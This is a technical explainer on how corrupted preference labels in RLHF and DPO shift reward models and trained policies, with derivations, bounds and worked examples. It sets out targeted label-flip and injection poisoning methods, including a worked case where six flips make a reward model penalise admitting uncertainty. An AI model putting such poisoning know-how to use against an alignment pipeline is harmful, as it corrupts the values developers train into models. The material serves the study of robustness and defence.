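# How corrupted preference labels change the policy learned from a reward model

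## From preference labels to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its outputs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers fit a scoring function to a large collection of these records, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula, such as helpfulness.

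A preference label records which response an annotator preferred, and some labels are wrong. Annotators misread responses or face pairs that are hard to rank. Some may mislabel on purpose, and anyone with write access to the stored data can alter it. The harm from a wrong label depends on how much it changes the reward model's scores, how much those scores then change the policy's behaviour, and whether the new behaviour is worse.

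### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the action is a response y to a prompt x, and π(y|x) is its probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task, which yields the reference policy π_ref. They then sample pairs of responses from π_ref and ask annotators to choose the one they prefer in each pair. This produces a dataset of n comparisons, each containing a prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l.

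To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how annotators choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It posits a reward r(x, y) for every response and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. When the gap is 0, an annotator is equally likely to choose either response. The probability of choosing the higher-reward response rises to 73% at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. Under this model, an honest annotator facing a gap of 1 still picks the lower-reward response 27% of the time, so even uncorrupted labels can favor the worse response. Corruption adds to this ordinary disagreement.

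The reward model is the function that developers fit to the labels. They choose it by maximum likelihood, which means picking the reward that makes the recorded labels most probable, or equivalently minimising

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all n comparisons. Suppose a hundred annotators compare the same two responses and 80 choose the first. If the reward model can set this gap without disturbing any other, the best fit is log(80/20), about 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 0.80.

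Real datasets rarely repeat a comparison that often, so the reward model has to generalise across comparisons. It is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by a linear layer that produces a single number. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) first analyses the case in which training adjusts only this last layer. The reward is then a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. Much of the theory of corrupted labels relies on this simplification or its counterpart for policies, the log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of features plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

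### Optimising the policy

With a fitted reward r in hand, developers look for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. The second is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses, and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

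This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π̂ and divide the objective by −β. The terms then regroup into KL(π ‖ π̂) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts, and this is now a quantity to minimise. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the minimum lies where the divergence is zero, at π = π̂.

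Training multiplies the reference policy's odds of y₁ against y₂ by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the trained policy is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the higher-reward response when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, note that all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward as β approaches zero, and that the policy stays at the reference as β grows without limit.

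The formula describes the best of all possible policies. Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for text, so in practice developers approximate this policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

### Direct preference optimisation

The exact solution also permits a shortcut. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. The derivation takes two lines:

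r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

The first line is the closed form solved for the reward. The second substitutes that reward into the Bradley-Terry model, where the β log Z(x) terms cancel. The probability of a label then depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so developers can train the policy directly by maximising the likelihood of the labels. The scaled log-ratio β log(π/π_ref) serves as a reward, and a wrong label affects the policy's parameters without first passing through a separate reward model.

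### Why only reward gaps matter

Z(x) cancels because it depends on the prompt but not on the response. Adding any term f(x) with this property to a reward r leaves every reward gap unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry model gives every label the same probability as before. The policy is also unchanged, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) of the closed form and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove both results.

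Labels therefore determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant doesn't affect the policy. If a corrupted dataset raised the fitted reward of every response to one prompt by 100, the trained model would behave exactly as before. Any useful measure of how much corruption has changed a reward therefore has to compare differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. This also gives attackers some freedom. Kusaka and colleagues point out that many different reward functions lead to the policy an attacker wants, and the attacker only needs to produce one of them.

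### Kinds of corruption

Suppose K of the n comparisons in the dataset are corrupted, and let ε = K/n be the corrupted fraction. The same ε can describe very different situations, depending on who or what chose the K comparisons and which parts of them could be changed.

A random flip reverses a label by chance, regardless of what the comparison contains. No adversary is involved, and only the label changes. Chowdhury and colleagues model this by reversing each label with the same probability ε, which must be below one half because at one half the labels would carry no information. Their analysis assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data.

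A targeted flip is a label that someone reverses because of its expected effect on the fitted reward or policy. Kusaka and colleagues consider a malicious annotator who can see the labelled dataset and set labels at will but cannot change the prompts or responses. They consider this the most realistic threat because labelling is the job that outsiders do. For DPO, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, define the attacker's task as finding the smallest set of flips that brings the trained policy within a given tolerance of the attacker's target policy. Their method requires the attacker to know a good deal, including the features of every pair, the reference policy and β. The attacker is also limited to the comparisons in the dataset, so for some target policies no set of flips will work.

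The same three researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), study how to defend against a less constrained adversary in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They allow any set of at most K flips, chosen for any reason, and assume that the defender knows an upper limit on K but not which labels were flipped. A guarantee against these attacks also covers up to K random flips, but a guarantee that assumes every label is equally likely to be flipped no longer holds if someone chooses which labels to flip.

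An attacker who can edit whole records can change responses as well as labels. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let the attacker inspect the collected data and then rewrite up to a fraction ε of the records in any way. They call this "Huber contamination", a term with a narrower meaning in Kamath's (2024) survey, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. There, a Huber adversary only adds points, and does so without seeing the sample. Kamath uses "strong contamination" for an adversary who sees the sample first and then replaces points. The attacker in Mandal and colleagues' paper fits this strong model, so their guarantees cover more than the name "Huber contamination" suggests.

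In an injection attack, an adversary adds new comparisons, supplying both the responses and the label, and leaves the existing ones unchanged. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) assume that this attacker knows the clean data, the reference policy and the training method, and can write a pair of responses whose features differ in any desired way. The last assumption is generous, and it removes the main obstacle for an attacker who flips labels, who can only use comparisons already in the dataset. Injection also enlarges the dataset. Adding K comparisons to a clean set of m gives n = m + K, and the corrupted fraction is K/(m + K).

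### Value, discounting and suboptimality

Judging whether a changed policy is worse requires a standard that does not come from the corrupted labels. This standard is the true objective, a reward function r*. When the model gives one response per prompt, the value of a policy is its average reward under r*.

Some of the theory deals with longer tasks, in which a system acts, reaches a new state and acts again. Each step has its own reward, and value is the expected sum of these rewards. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9, so a γ close to 1 lets small errors per step accumulate into large ones. Nika and colleagues treat the one-response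 case as the special case γ = 0, in which only the immediate reward counts and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. Mandal and colleagues sum undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps.

Suboptimality is the value of a benchmark policy minus the value of the policy in question, both under the true reward r*. Chowdhury and colleagues use as their benchmark the policy that maximises the penalised objective under r*, but they compare policies on reward alone. The penalty lowers the benchmark's reward by keeping it near the reference policy, so a policy further from the reference could in principle earn more reward and have negative suboptimality.

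### Three meanings of a changed policy

Claims that corrupted labels "changed the policy" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In research on attacks, an attack usually counts as successful if the trained policy reaches a target policy chosen by the attacker. Nika and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both require the policy to come within a set tolerance of the target in ℓ1 distance, which is the sum over responses of the absolute differences in probability. For a single prompt, this distance ranges from 0 to 2.

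Work on defences tends to focus on drift from the clean policy, which the same procedure would have learned from uncorrupted labels. In their paper on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the policy trained on attacked data and the clean policy. *COPA* (2022), a paper on reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, uses a stricter criterion that allows no drift in a given state. It defines a policy as stable in that state if poisoning up to a stated number of records cannot change the action the policy takes there.

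The remaining meaning is loss of value under the true objective. *COPA* treats this loss separately from stability, with a lower bound on the total reward the poisoned policy collects. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also separate the two, with one certificate for individual actions and another for expected total reward.

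A small example shows why the separation is needed. A traveller asks for a route, and two routes, A and B, are equally good under the true objective. The reference policy suggests each half the time. Because of sampling noise, the reward fitted to clean labels puts A ahead by 0.1. After a few labels are flipped, the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.1. With β = 0.05, the closed form gives odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the route with the higher fitted reward. The clean policy therefore suggests A 88% of the time, and the corrupted policy suggests it 12% of the time. The ℓ1 distance between the policies is 1.52 out of a possible 2, yet both serve the traveller equally well. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves a similar general result for training without a penalty: where several actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the optimal policy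 from one action to another while barely changing the optimal value.

Drift and loss of value are still connected, and simple bookkeeping shows how:

suboptimality of the corrupted policy = suboptimality of the clean policy + (value of the clean policy − value of the corrupted policy).

A bound on how far corrupted labels move the policy limits only the true reward lost relative to the clean policy, the one trained on uncorrupted labels. When the model gives one response per prompt, this loss is at most the average ℓ1 distance between the two policies times the largest absolute true reward. No such bound limits the suboptimality of the clean policy itself, which can be large with every label intact if honest annotators reward the wrong thing. In that case, corruption may even increase the true reward, because a policy that moves away from a bad clean policy can move towards a better one.

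## How flipped labels move the fitted reward

### One pair of responses

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and 70 of them prefer A. A reward model fitted to this pair alone gives A a reward ln(70/30), or 0.847, higher than B's. If an attacker flips ten of the labels that favour A, the count becomes 60 to 40 and the fitted gap falls to 0.405. Flipping twenty produces a tie and a gap of zero, and flipping twenty-one puts B ahead by 51 to 49.

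Random flips do less damage because some of them cancel out. Reversing ten of the 100 labels at random hits, on average, seven labels for A and three for B. A loses seven votes and gains three, which leaves 66 to 34 and a gap of 0.663. More generally, if annotators prefer A with probability p and chance reverses each label with probability ε, the probability that a label records a preference for A becomes

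p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flipping each label at random with probability ε multiplies a preference's expected distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.3, a count of 70 to 30 in favour of A becomes 58 to 42 in expectation, which gives a reward gap of 0.323, still in favour of A. Flipping thirty of the labels that favour A would instead leave a count of 40 to 60 and a gap of 0.405 in favour of B. Under random flips, the preferred response keeps its expected lead as long as ε is below one half.

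*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on learning multi-step tasks from comparisons, derives the same factor for the average label and notes that the variance of each label does not shrink with it. Restoring the original precision therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or about six times as many at ε = 0.3. With few labels, random flips can also reverse a majority. If each label flips with probability 0.3, a 70 to 30 majority becomes a minority about 3% of the time. A 7 to 3 majority becomes a minority about 18% of the time and a tie another 23% of the time.

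Experiments on ranking are consistent with this. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) reports a near-optimal ranking when coin tosses replaced 30% of the comparison outcomes. This amounts to flipping about 15% of them, since a coin toss matches the genuine outcome half the time. When the genuine outcomes were very noisy, however, the ranking missed the accuracy target whatever the share of coin tosses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that, for reward models trained on text, predicted preference probabilities clustered around 0.5 as the share of flipped labels rose, as the formula predicts.

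### When random flips change the order

The result that random flips preserve the sign of a gap depends on three conditions: there are many labels, every label has the same flip rate, and the reward model fits the gap for each pair separately. The last two conditions can easily fail in real datasets.

If a fault in the labelling software reverses 30% of the labels that favour A and none of those that favour B, it reverses 21 labels on average in the example above, exactly the number an attacker needs to put B ahead. Nobody chose those labels for their effect, but all the errors favour B. Annotators who tend to pick the response on the left can do similar harm. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* shows that this habit adds a term that depends only on the order of presentation, so it favours A if annotators usually see A on the left. Shuffling the order removes the systematic part of this error.

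Flip rates that differ between pairs can also change a ranking, even if every rate is below one half. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time and C to B 65% of the time, and nobody compares A with C. A reward model fitted to clean labels scores A 0.847 above B and C 0.619 above B, so A ranks highest. If 30% of the labels on A and B flip at random and the labels on C and B stay clean, A's lead over B falls to 0.323 and C ranks highest.

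Some unequal error rates are fairly harmless. People make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this. An annotator facing a true reward gap Δ gives the correct label with probability σ(bΔ), where b measures annotation quality. At b = 0 the labels are coin tosses, and as b grows they approach perfect accuracy. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so with enough labels the fit recovers bΔ for every pair. If b > 0, this scales every gap by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

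Flipping labels at a uniform rate shrinks large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. This can change the ranking when the reward model has to infer one gap from others. Suppose response Q beats S by a reward gap of 3, P beats R by 1.4 and R beats S by 1.4, and there are no other comparisons. With clean labels, P is 2.8 above S, just below Q. If 10% of all labels are flipped at random, the gap of 3 falls to 1.83 and each gap of 1.4 falls to 1.06. P is then 2.11 above S and ranks above Q, even though every compared pair keeps its original order.

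A reward model for text constantly relies on this kind of inference because it has to score responses that no annotator has seen.

### Linear rewards

The simplest reward model is linear, a weighted sum of fixed features. Let θ be the vector of weights and, for each comparison, let v be the features of the recorded winner minus those of the recorded loser. The reward gap between the two is θ·v, and the comparison adds −log σ(θ·v) to the loss.

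Training stops where the gradient of the total loss is zero, so the effect of a flip on the gradient determines where the weights end up. Before the flip, the comparison contributes −(1 − σ(θ·v))v to the gradient. The flip swaps winner and loser, which changes v to −v, and the contribution becomes σ(θ·v)v. Subtracting one from the other gives

σ(θ·v)v + (1 − σ(θ·v))v = v.

Flipping a label shifts the gradient by exactly v, whatever the current weights are, because the terms containing θ cancel. Yang and colleagues prove this for log-linear DPO, where the shift is βv, and show that the same argument applies to linear reward models.

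The example of A and B is the case with a single feature. When the gap is g, the gradient of the total loss is 100σ(g) − 70. Flipping a label that favors A adds 1 to the gradient, so after ten such flips training stops where σ(g) = 0.6. Flipping a label that favors B subtracts 1. Ten random flips therefore raise the gradient by 7 − 3 = 4 on average, while ten flips targeted at labels favoring A raise it by 10.

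How far the weights move in response depends on how sharply the loss curves. A loss is strongly convex with constant m if its curvature is at least m in every direction. The gradients at any two sets of weights then differ by at least m times the distance between them. Let θ_clean be the weights fitted to the clean labels and θ_flip the weights fitted after K flips. The gradient of the corrupted loss is zero at θ_flip. At θ_clean it equals the sum of the K feature differences, because the clean gradient there is zero and each flip added its own v. It follows that

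‖θ_flip − θ_clean‖ ≤ ‖v₁ + … + v_K‖ / m ≤ (‖v₁‖ + … + ‖v_K‖) / m,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Yang and colleagues use the same argument to measure how close an attack comes to its target. If no response's features have length greater than 1, each v has length at most 2 and the weights move by at most 2K/m. The gap between any two responses then changes by at most this distance times the length of their own feature difference.

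The bound can be fairly tight. In the example, each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the fitted probability that A wins. As p falls from 0.7 to 0.6, p(1 − p) is at least 0.21, so 100 comparisons give m = 21. Ten targeted flips can move the gap by at most 10/21, or 0.476, and in the example they move it by 0.442.

The last step of the bound adds up the lengths of the shifts, as if every flip pushed the fitted reward in the same direction. The bound therefore describes a well-organised attack better than random errors, whose shifts partly cancel.

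### Why rarely compared features are fragile

More data might be expected to make m larger and the bound smaller. That only works if the new comparisons carry information about the weakest direction. For a linear reward, a lower bound on the curvature of the total loss is

m ≥ n · c · λ_min.

Here c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the comparisons and the weights that training might visit, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of vvᵀ. If you average the squared feature differences along each direction in feature space, λ_min is the smallest of those averages. Yang and colleagues use this expression for the averaged DPO loss, with an extra factor of β² and without the n. They also assume that the weights stay within a bounded region, because as the gaps grow, p(1 − p) approaches zero and so does the curvature.

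In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 comparisons, 9,980 pairs of responses differ only in clarity, and annotators choose the clearer response 70% of the time. The other 20 pairs differ only in whether the response admits uncertainty, and in 15 of them annotators choose the one that does. The fitted weight on clarity is 0.847, and the weight on admitting uncertainty is ln(15/5), or 1.10.

Flipping six of the 20 labels leaves 9 in favour of admitting uncertainty and 11 against. The weight on admitting uncertainty drops from 1.10 to −0.20, so the reward model penalises it even though most annotators preferred it. The attacker has altered 0.06% of the dataset. Six flips targeting clarity instead would have lowered the weight on clarity by about 0.003.

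Another 10,000 comparisons about clarity would leave m unchanged, because they would add curvature only along the clarity direction and the 20 comparisons about uncertainty would still determine m. They would, however, halve the corrupted fraction, so the total number of comparisons is a poor guide to how secure any one feature is. With six flips, a bound based on a single m limits the change in any weight to 1.6, which is reasonable for uncertainty but hundreds of times too large for clarity.

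If the responses never differ in some feature, the loss has no curvature in that direction and the labels provide no information about the feature's weight. Developers can add a penalty on the size of the weights, as Yang and colleagues do in their DPO loss by penalising squared distance from the reference parameters. The penalty adds a fixed amount of curvature in every direction, so it limits how far flipped labels can move the fit even in directions without data. But it also pulls the fit away from what clean labels would have produced.

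### When training also changes the features

All of this assumes fixed features, which holds exactly when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. When they also train the layers below, a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, which Yang and colleagues show is the gradient of the winner's reward minus the gradient of the loser's reward. But both gradients now depend on the current parameters, so they change during training.

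The bound on the weights does not carry over to neural networks, because its proof needs a loss that curves upwards everywhere, and a neural network's loss generally does not. The loss can have several minima, and a small change early in training may lead to a different one. Even if a set of flips makes the gradient zero at some chosen parameters, training may settle elsewhere. Yang and colleagues point out that their identity gives only a local condition in this case, and that computing the shifts requires a separate backpropagation pass for each comparison.

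A flipped label can also change the features, which the linear theory treats as fixed, and so change the scores of responses that have little in common with the flipped comparison. The linear result is still useful for seeing which labels have leverage, and it provides a guarantee when the features are frozen. That guarantee doesn't extend to a fully trained reward model.

### Near-certain preferences

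The fitted reward gap changes with the preference probability p at a rate of 1/(p(1 − p)). Near an even split, a change of one percentage point in p moves the gap by about 0.04. Near 99% agreement, the rate is about 25 times higher because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to about 0.01.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study what this does to comparisons that are not in the dataset. Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gaps add up, so the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Written in terms of probabilities, this becomes

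p_AC = 1 / (1 + (1 − p_AB)(1 − p_BC) / (p_AB · p_BC)),

where p_AB is the probability that annotators prefer A to B, and likewise for the others. The formula says that odds multiply. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they are 6 to 1 for A over C.

When two strong preferences pull in opposite directions, a small change in one can greatly change the predicted preference for a different pair. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, annotators nearly always prefer A to B and nearly always prefer C to B, with p_BC = 0.02. If p_AB is 0.9999, the formula gives p_AC = 0.995, so A is almost certain to beat C. (The paper prints about 0.96, which does not follow from its formula.) Lowering p_AB by about two percentage points, to 0.9801, reduces p_AC to 0.50.

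A preference probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a reward gap of 9.2 between A and B, and 0.9801 to a gap of 3.9. The probabilities are close, but the gaps differ by more than 5, and the gaps carry over to the comparison with C. Out of 10,000 labels, the first probability corresponds to 1 dissenting label and the second to 199, so a sample of 100 labels would barely distinguish the two cases.

Random flips can cause the same problem. If p_AB = 0.9999 and p_BC = 0.02, randomly reversing 2% of all labels changes the recorded probabilities to about 0.98 and 0.04, and the implied p_AC falls from 0.995 to 0.67. Someone who checked only the pairs in the dataset would see almost no change.

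How often this matters depends on how many strong preferences a dataset contains. Xu and Kankanhalli derive the share of all possible pairs (p_AB, p_BC) for which p_AC changes at least M times as fast as p_AB, which is about 7% for M = 2 and 0.3% for M = 10. These pairs lie in the corners where one preference is close to 0 and the other close to 1. Few pairs would fall there in a dataset full of hard choices, but more would if the dataset compared good responses with obviously bad ones.

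The researchers also trained a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with DPO on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, and the first and third were never compared. The share of comparisons in which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The researchers then asked each trained model 200 times which animal it preferred. The preference between the first and third animals jumped from near 0 to near 1 over comparatively small changes in the training data.

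However, some jumps did not occur where the formula predicts. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and optimisation difficulties may be responsible. The experiment confirms that abrupt changes happen in a trained model, but it is weaker evidence that the Bradley-Terry formula explains them. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, but human preferences sometimes aren't.

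### How few votes can decide a ranking

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how sensitive Bradley-Terry fits are by asking how few votes they could remove and still change which language model ranked first. Their data come mostly from public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users submit a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard fits one Bradley-Terry score per model and ranks the models by score.

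The method uses a first-order approximation to estimate how much each vote contributes to the difference between two models' scores, because trying every possible subset of votes would take far too long. It removes the votes that most favour the current order, then refits the scores exactly without them. The exact refit confirms any change of leader that the method reports, but the method can miss a change because several votes can matter jointly even if none of them looks important alone.

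The table shows how many removed votes were enough to change the top position. The last column uses a more cautious ranking, in which models with overlapping confidence intervals share a position. It counts any change in the set of models ranked first.

| Dataset | Judges | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the top set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
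| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

MT-bench is the most robust of these. Huang and colleagues think this may be because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. It also ranks only six models.

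Two of 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena decided whether GPT-4-0125-preview or GPT-4-1106-preview ranked first. In both, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas. Without those votes, it overtakes GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two originally led, but only this order fits the votes it lists.) When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it picked the GPT-4 answer both times. The votes may have been mistakes, but they may also have been honest differences of taste.

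Removing votes at random had much less effect. The researchers ran 100 trials on each dataset, deleting a random 1% of the votes each time. The leader on Chatbot Arena's human votes stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials, and the leaders on all the other datasets stayed first every time.

Much of the fragility comes from how close the top models' scores are. The researchers had to remove 38 votes to change the leader after excluding every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, and 63 after excluding the models in second to fifth place. Those 63 votes are still only about 0.1% of the original votes, so close competition doesn't fully explain the fragility.

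These results partly carry over to reward models, because a leaderboard score is a linear reward whose features record only which model wrote the response. The gradient argument therefore applies to it directly. Removing a vote shifts the gradient by (1 − p)v, where p is the fitted probability of the recorded outcome. Flipping the vote shifts it by v, which is in the same direction and at least as large. For an upset, such as a GPT-4 model losing to a much weaker one, p is small and the two shifts are nearly equal. Flipping the two decisive votes would therefore change the leader just as surely as deleting them.

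These counts do not carry over to reward models for text, because a leaderboard has many votes on each model, while a reward model's labels are spread over responses that may each appear only once. A change of leader also does not show how large the gap between the scores is. The top two scores on Chatbot Arena were so close that a tiny change in reward swapped them. A change that small may have little effect on a policy, depending on β, which controls how strongly the policy responds to small differences in reward.

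## How a changed reward changes the policy

In the example of responses A and B, flipping ten of 100 labels cut A's reward lead from 0.847 to 0.405. Whether this noticeably changes the policy's behaviour depends on how training uses that lead. Reinforcement learning researchers worked out much of the relevant theory long before anyone trained language models on preferences. Most of it concerns systems that act over many steps, and the one-response case is the special case where the discount factor γ is 0.

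Let r be the reward fitted to clean labels and r̃ the reward fitted to corrupted ones. Let δ be the largest absolute difference between r and r̃ over all states and actions. The same algebra holds if r is the true objective, but δ then includes errors that the corrupted labels did not cause. The analysis first covers training that only maximises reward, then adds the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

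### How much value a wrong reward can cost

Take any fixed policy and score it under both rewards. The two scores differ by at most δ at each step, and a step t ahead counts for γ^t, so the totals differ by at most

δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ).

This holds for every policy, including the optimal policies for r and r̃. Each earns nearly as much under the other reward, so the two optimal values are within δ/(1 − γ) of each other.

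Now suppose training finds a policy π̃ that is optimal for the wrong reward r̃, while π* is optimal for r. Write V_r(π) for the value of π under r. Adding and subtracting the values of both policies under r̃ gives

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̃) = [V_r(π*) − V_r̃(π*)] + [V_r̃(π*) − V_r̃(π̃)] + [V_r̃(π̃) − V_r(π̃)].

The first and last brackets each compare one policy under two rewards, so each is at most δ/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is at most zero because no policy has a higher value than π̃ under r̃. The value of π̃ under the true reward is therefore at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy. If the optimiser instead finds a policy whose value under r̃ is within η of the best, the middle bracket is at most η and the bound becomes 2δ/(1 − γ) + η.

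The factor of two is necessary. Suppose a system chooses between the same two actions at every step, with γ = 0.9. One action has a reward of 1 and the other 0.82. Errors of 0.1 lower the first to 0.9 and raise the second to 0.92, so the system always picks the worse action. It loses 0.18 per step, or 1.8 in total discounted reward, while the bound is 2.

### Where these bounds come from

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a more general version of the fixed-policy bound, which they called the simulation lemma. They wanted to know how accurately a system must model its environment to plan reliably with that model. Their lemma covers errors in the rewards and in the transition probabilities, which govern what state follows each action. Transition errors are harder to handle because they can change which states the system reaches. Reward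 errors alone change the total reward over T steps by at most T times the largest error, and discounting replaces T with 1/(1 − γ).

Corrupted preference labels affect only the rewards. Xu points out that the transitions are deterministic for a language model writing one word or word fragment at a time, because the next state is the text so far plus what the model just added.

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) gives a bound similar to the policy-loss bound, but for errors in estimated values. If the estimated optimal value of every state is within c of the correct one, a policy that picks the action that looks best under those estimates loses at most 2γc/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee credit Bertsekas with a slightly looser version from 1987.

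Singh and Yee also allow for errors in the rewards. With a value error of δ/(1 − γ) and a reward error of δ, their result gives a loss of at most 2δ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 that is 200δ, ten times the direct bound of 20δ. Their bound is looser because it covers any pattern of errors in the value estimates, including patterns that cause a new mistake at every step, while the direct argument uses the fact that all the value errors come from one wrong reward function.

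### When the best action stays the same

A policy can lose little value and still behave very differently. Singh and Yee warn about this in tasks whose only reward comes from reaching a goal. If the goal gives a reward of 1, is 50 steps away and γ = 0.9, reaching it is worth about 0.005 at the start. A policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much, so even a tight bound on lost value might not rule it out.

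Behaviour has its own guarantee, which depends on how clearly the best action beats the alternatives. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The action gap in a state is the difference between its best and second-best Q. Changing r to r̃ moves every Q by at most δ/(1 − γ). In the worst case the best action falls by that much and the runner-up rises by as much, so the optimal policy stays the same if

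δ < (1 − γ)/2 × (smallest action gap in any state).

With γ = 0.9 and a smallest gap of 1 between the values of the best action and the runner-up, reward errors below 0.05 don't change the policy. Larger errors can change it if the two actions lead to separate sequences of states, because the rewards that follow the best action might all be too low and those that follow the runner-up all too high.

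*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this reasoning to an attacker who alters rewards while a system is learning. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, the learned Q-values eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the correct ones, and if Δ is small enough, the system still learns the optimal policy. As a defence, the paper suggests designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions.

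Suppose an attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy, and let D be the largest amount by which the Q-value of any other action exceeds that of the target action in the same state. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) shows that changing each reward by about (1 + γ)D/2 is enough. The Q-values only have to move by D/2, since the attacker can raise those of the target actions and lower the others. The reward that produces a given set of Q-values is Q(s, a) minus γ times the expected best Q-value in the next state, so moving every Q-value by up to D/2 changes each reward by at most (1 + γ)D/2. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) considers an attacker with a limit on each reward change, and finds that an attack exists whenever the limit exceeds this same threshold.

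These two thresholds are far apart when γ is close to 1. Suppose the smallest action gap is 1 and the attacker wants the policy to switch to the second-best action in that state alone. At γ = 0.9, reward changes below 0.05 always fail and changes above 0.95 can always succeed. Between those values, the outcome depends on which states the actions lead to. At γ = 0, both thresholds equal half the gap. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, a reward error below half the gap between the top two responses cannot change which response is best, but an error just above half can.

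This gives little protection for most prompts. A good answer can usually be reworded in many ways that earn almost the same reward, so the gap between the top two responses is close to zero.

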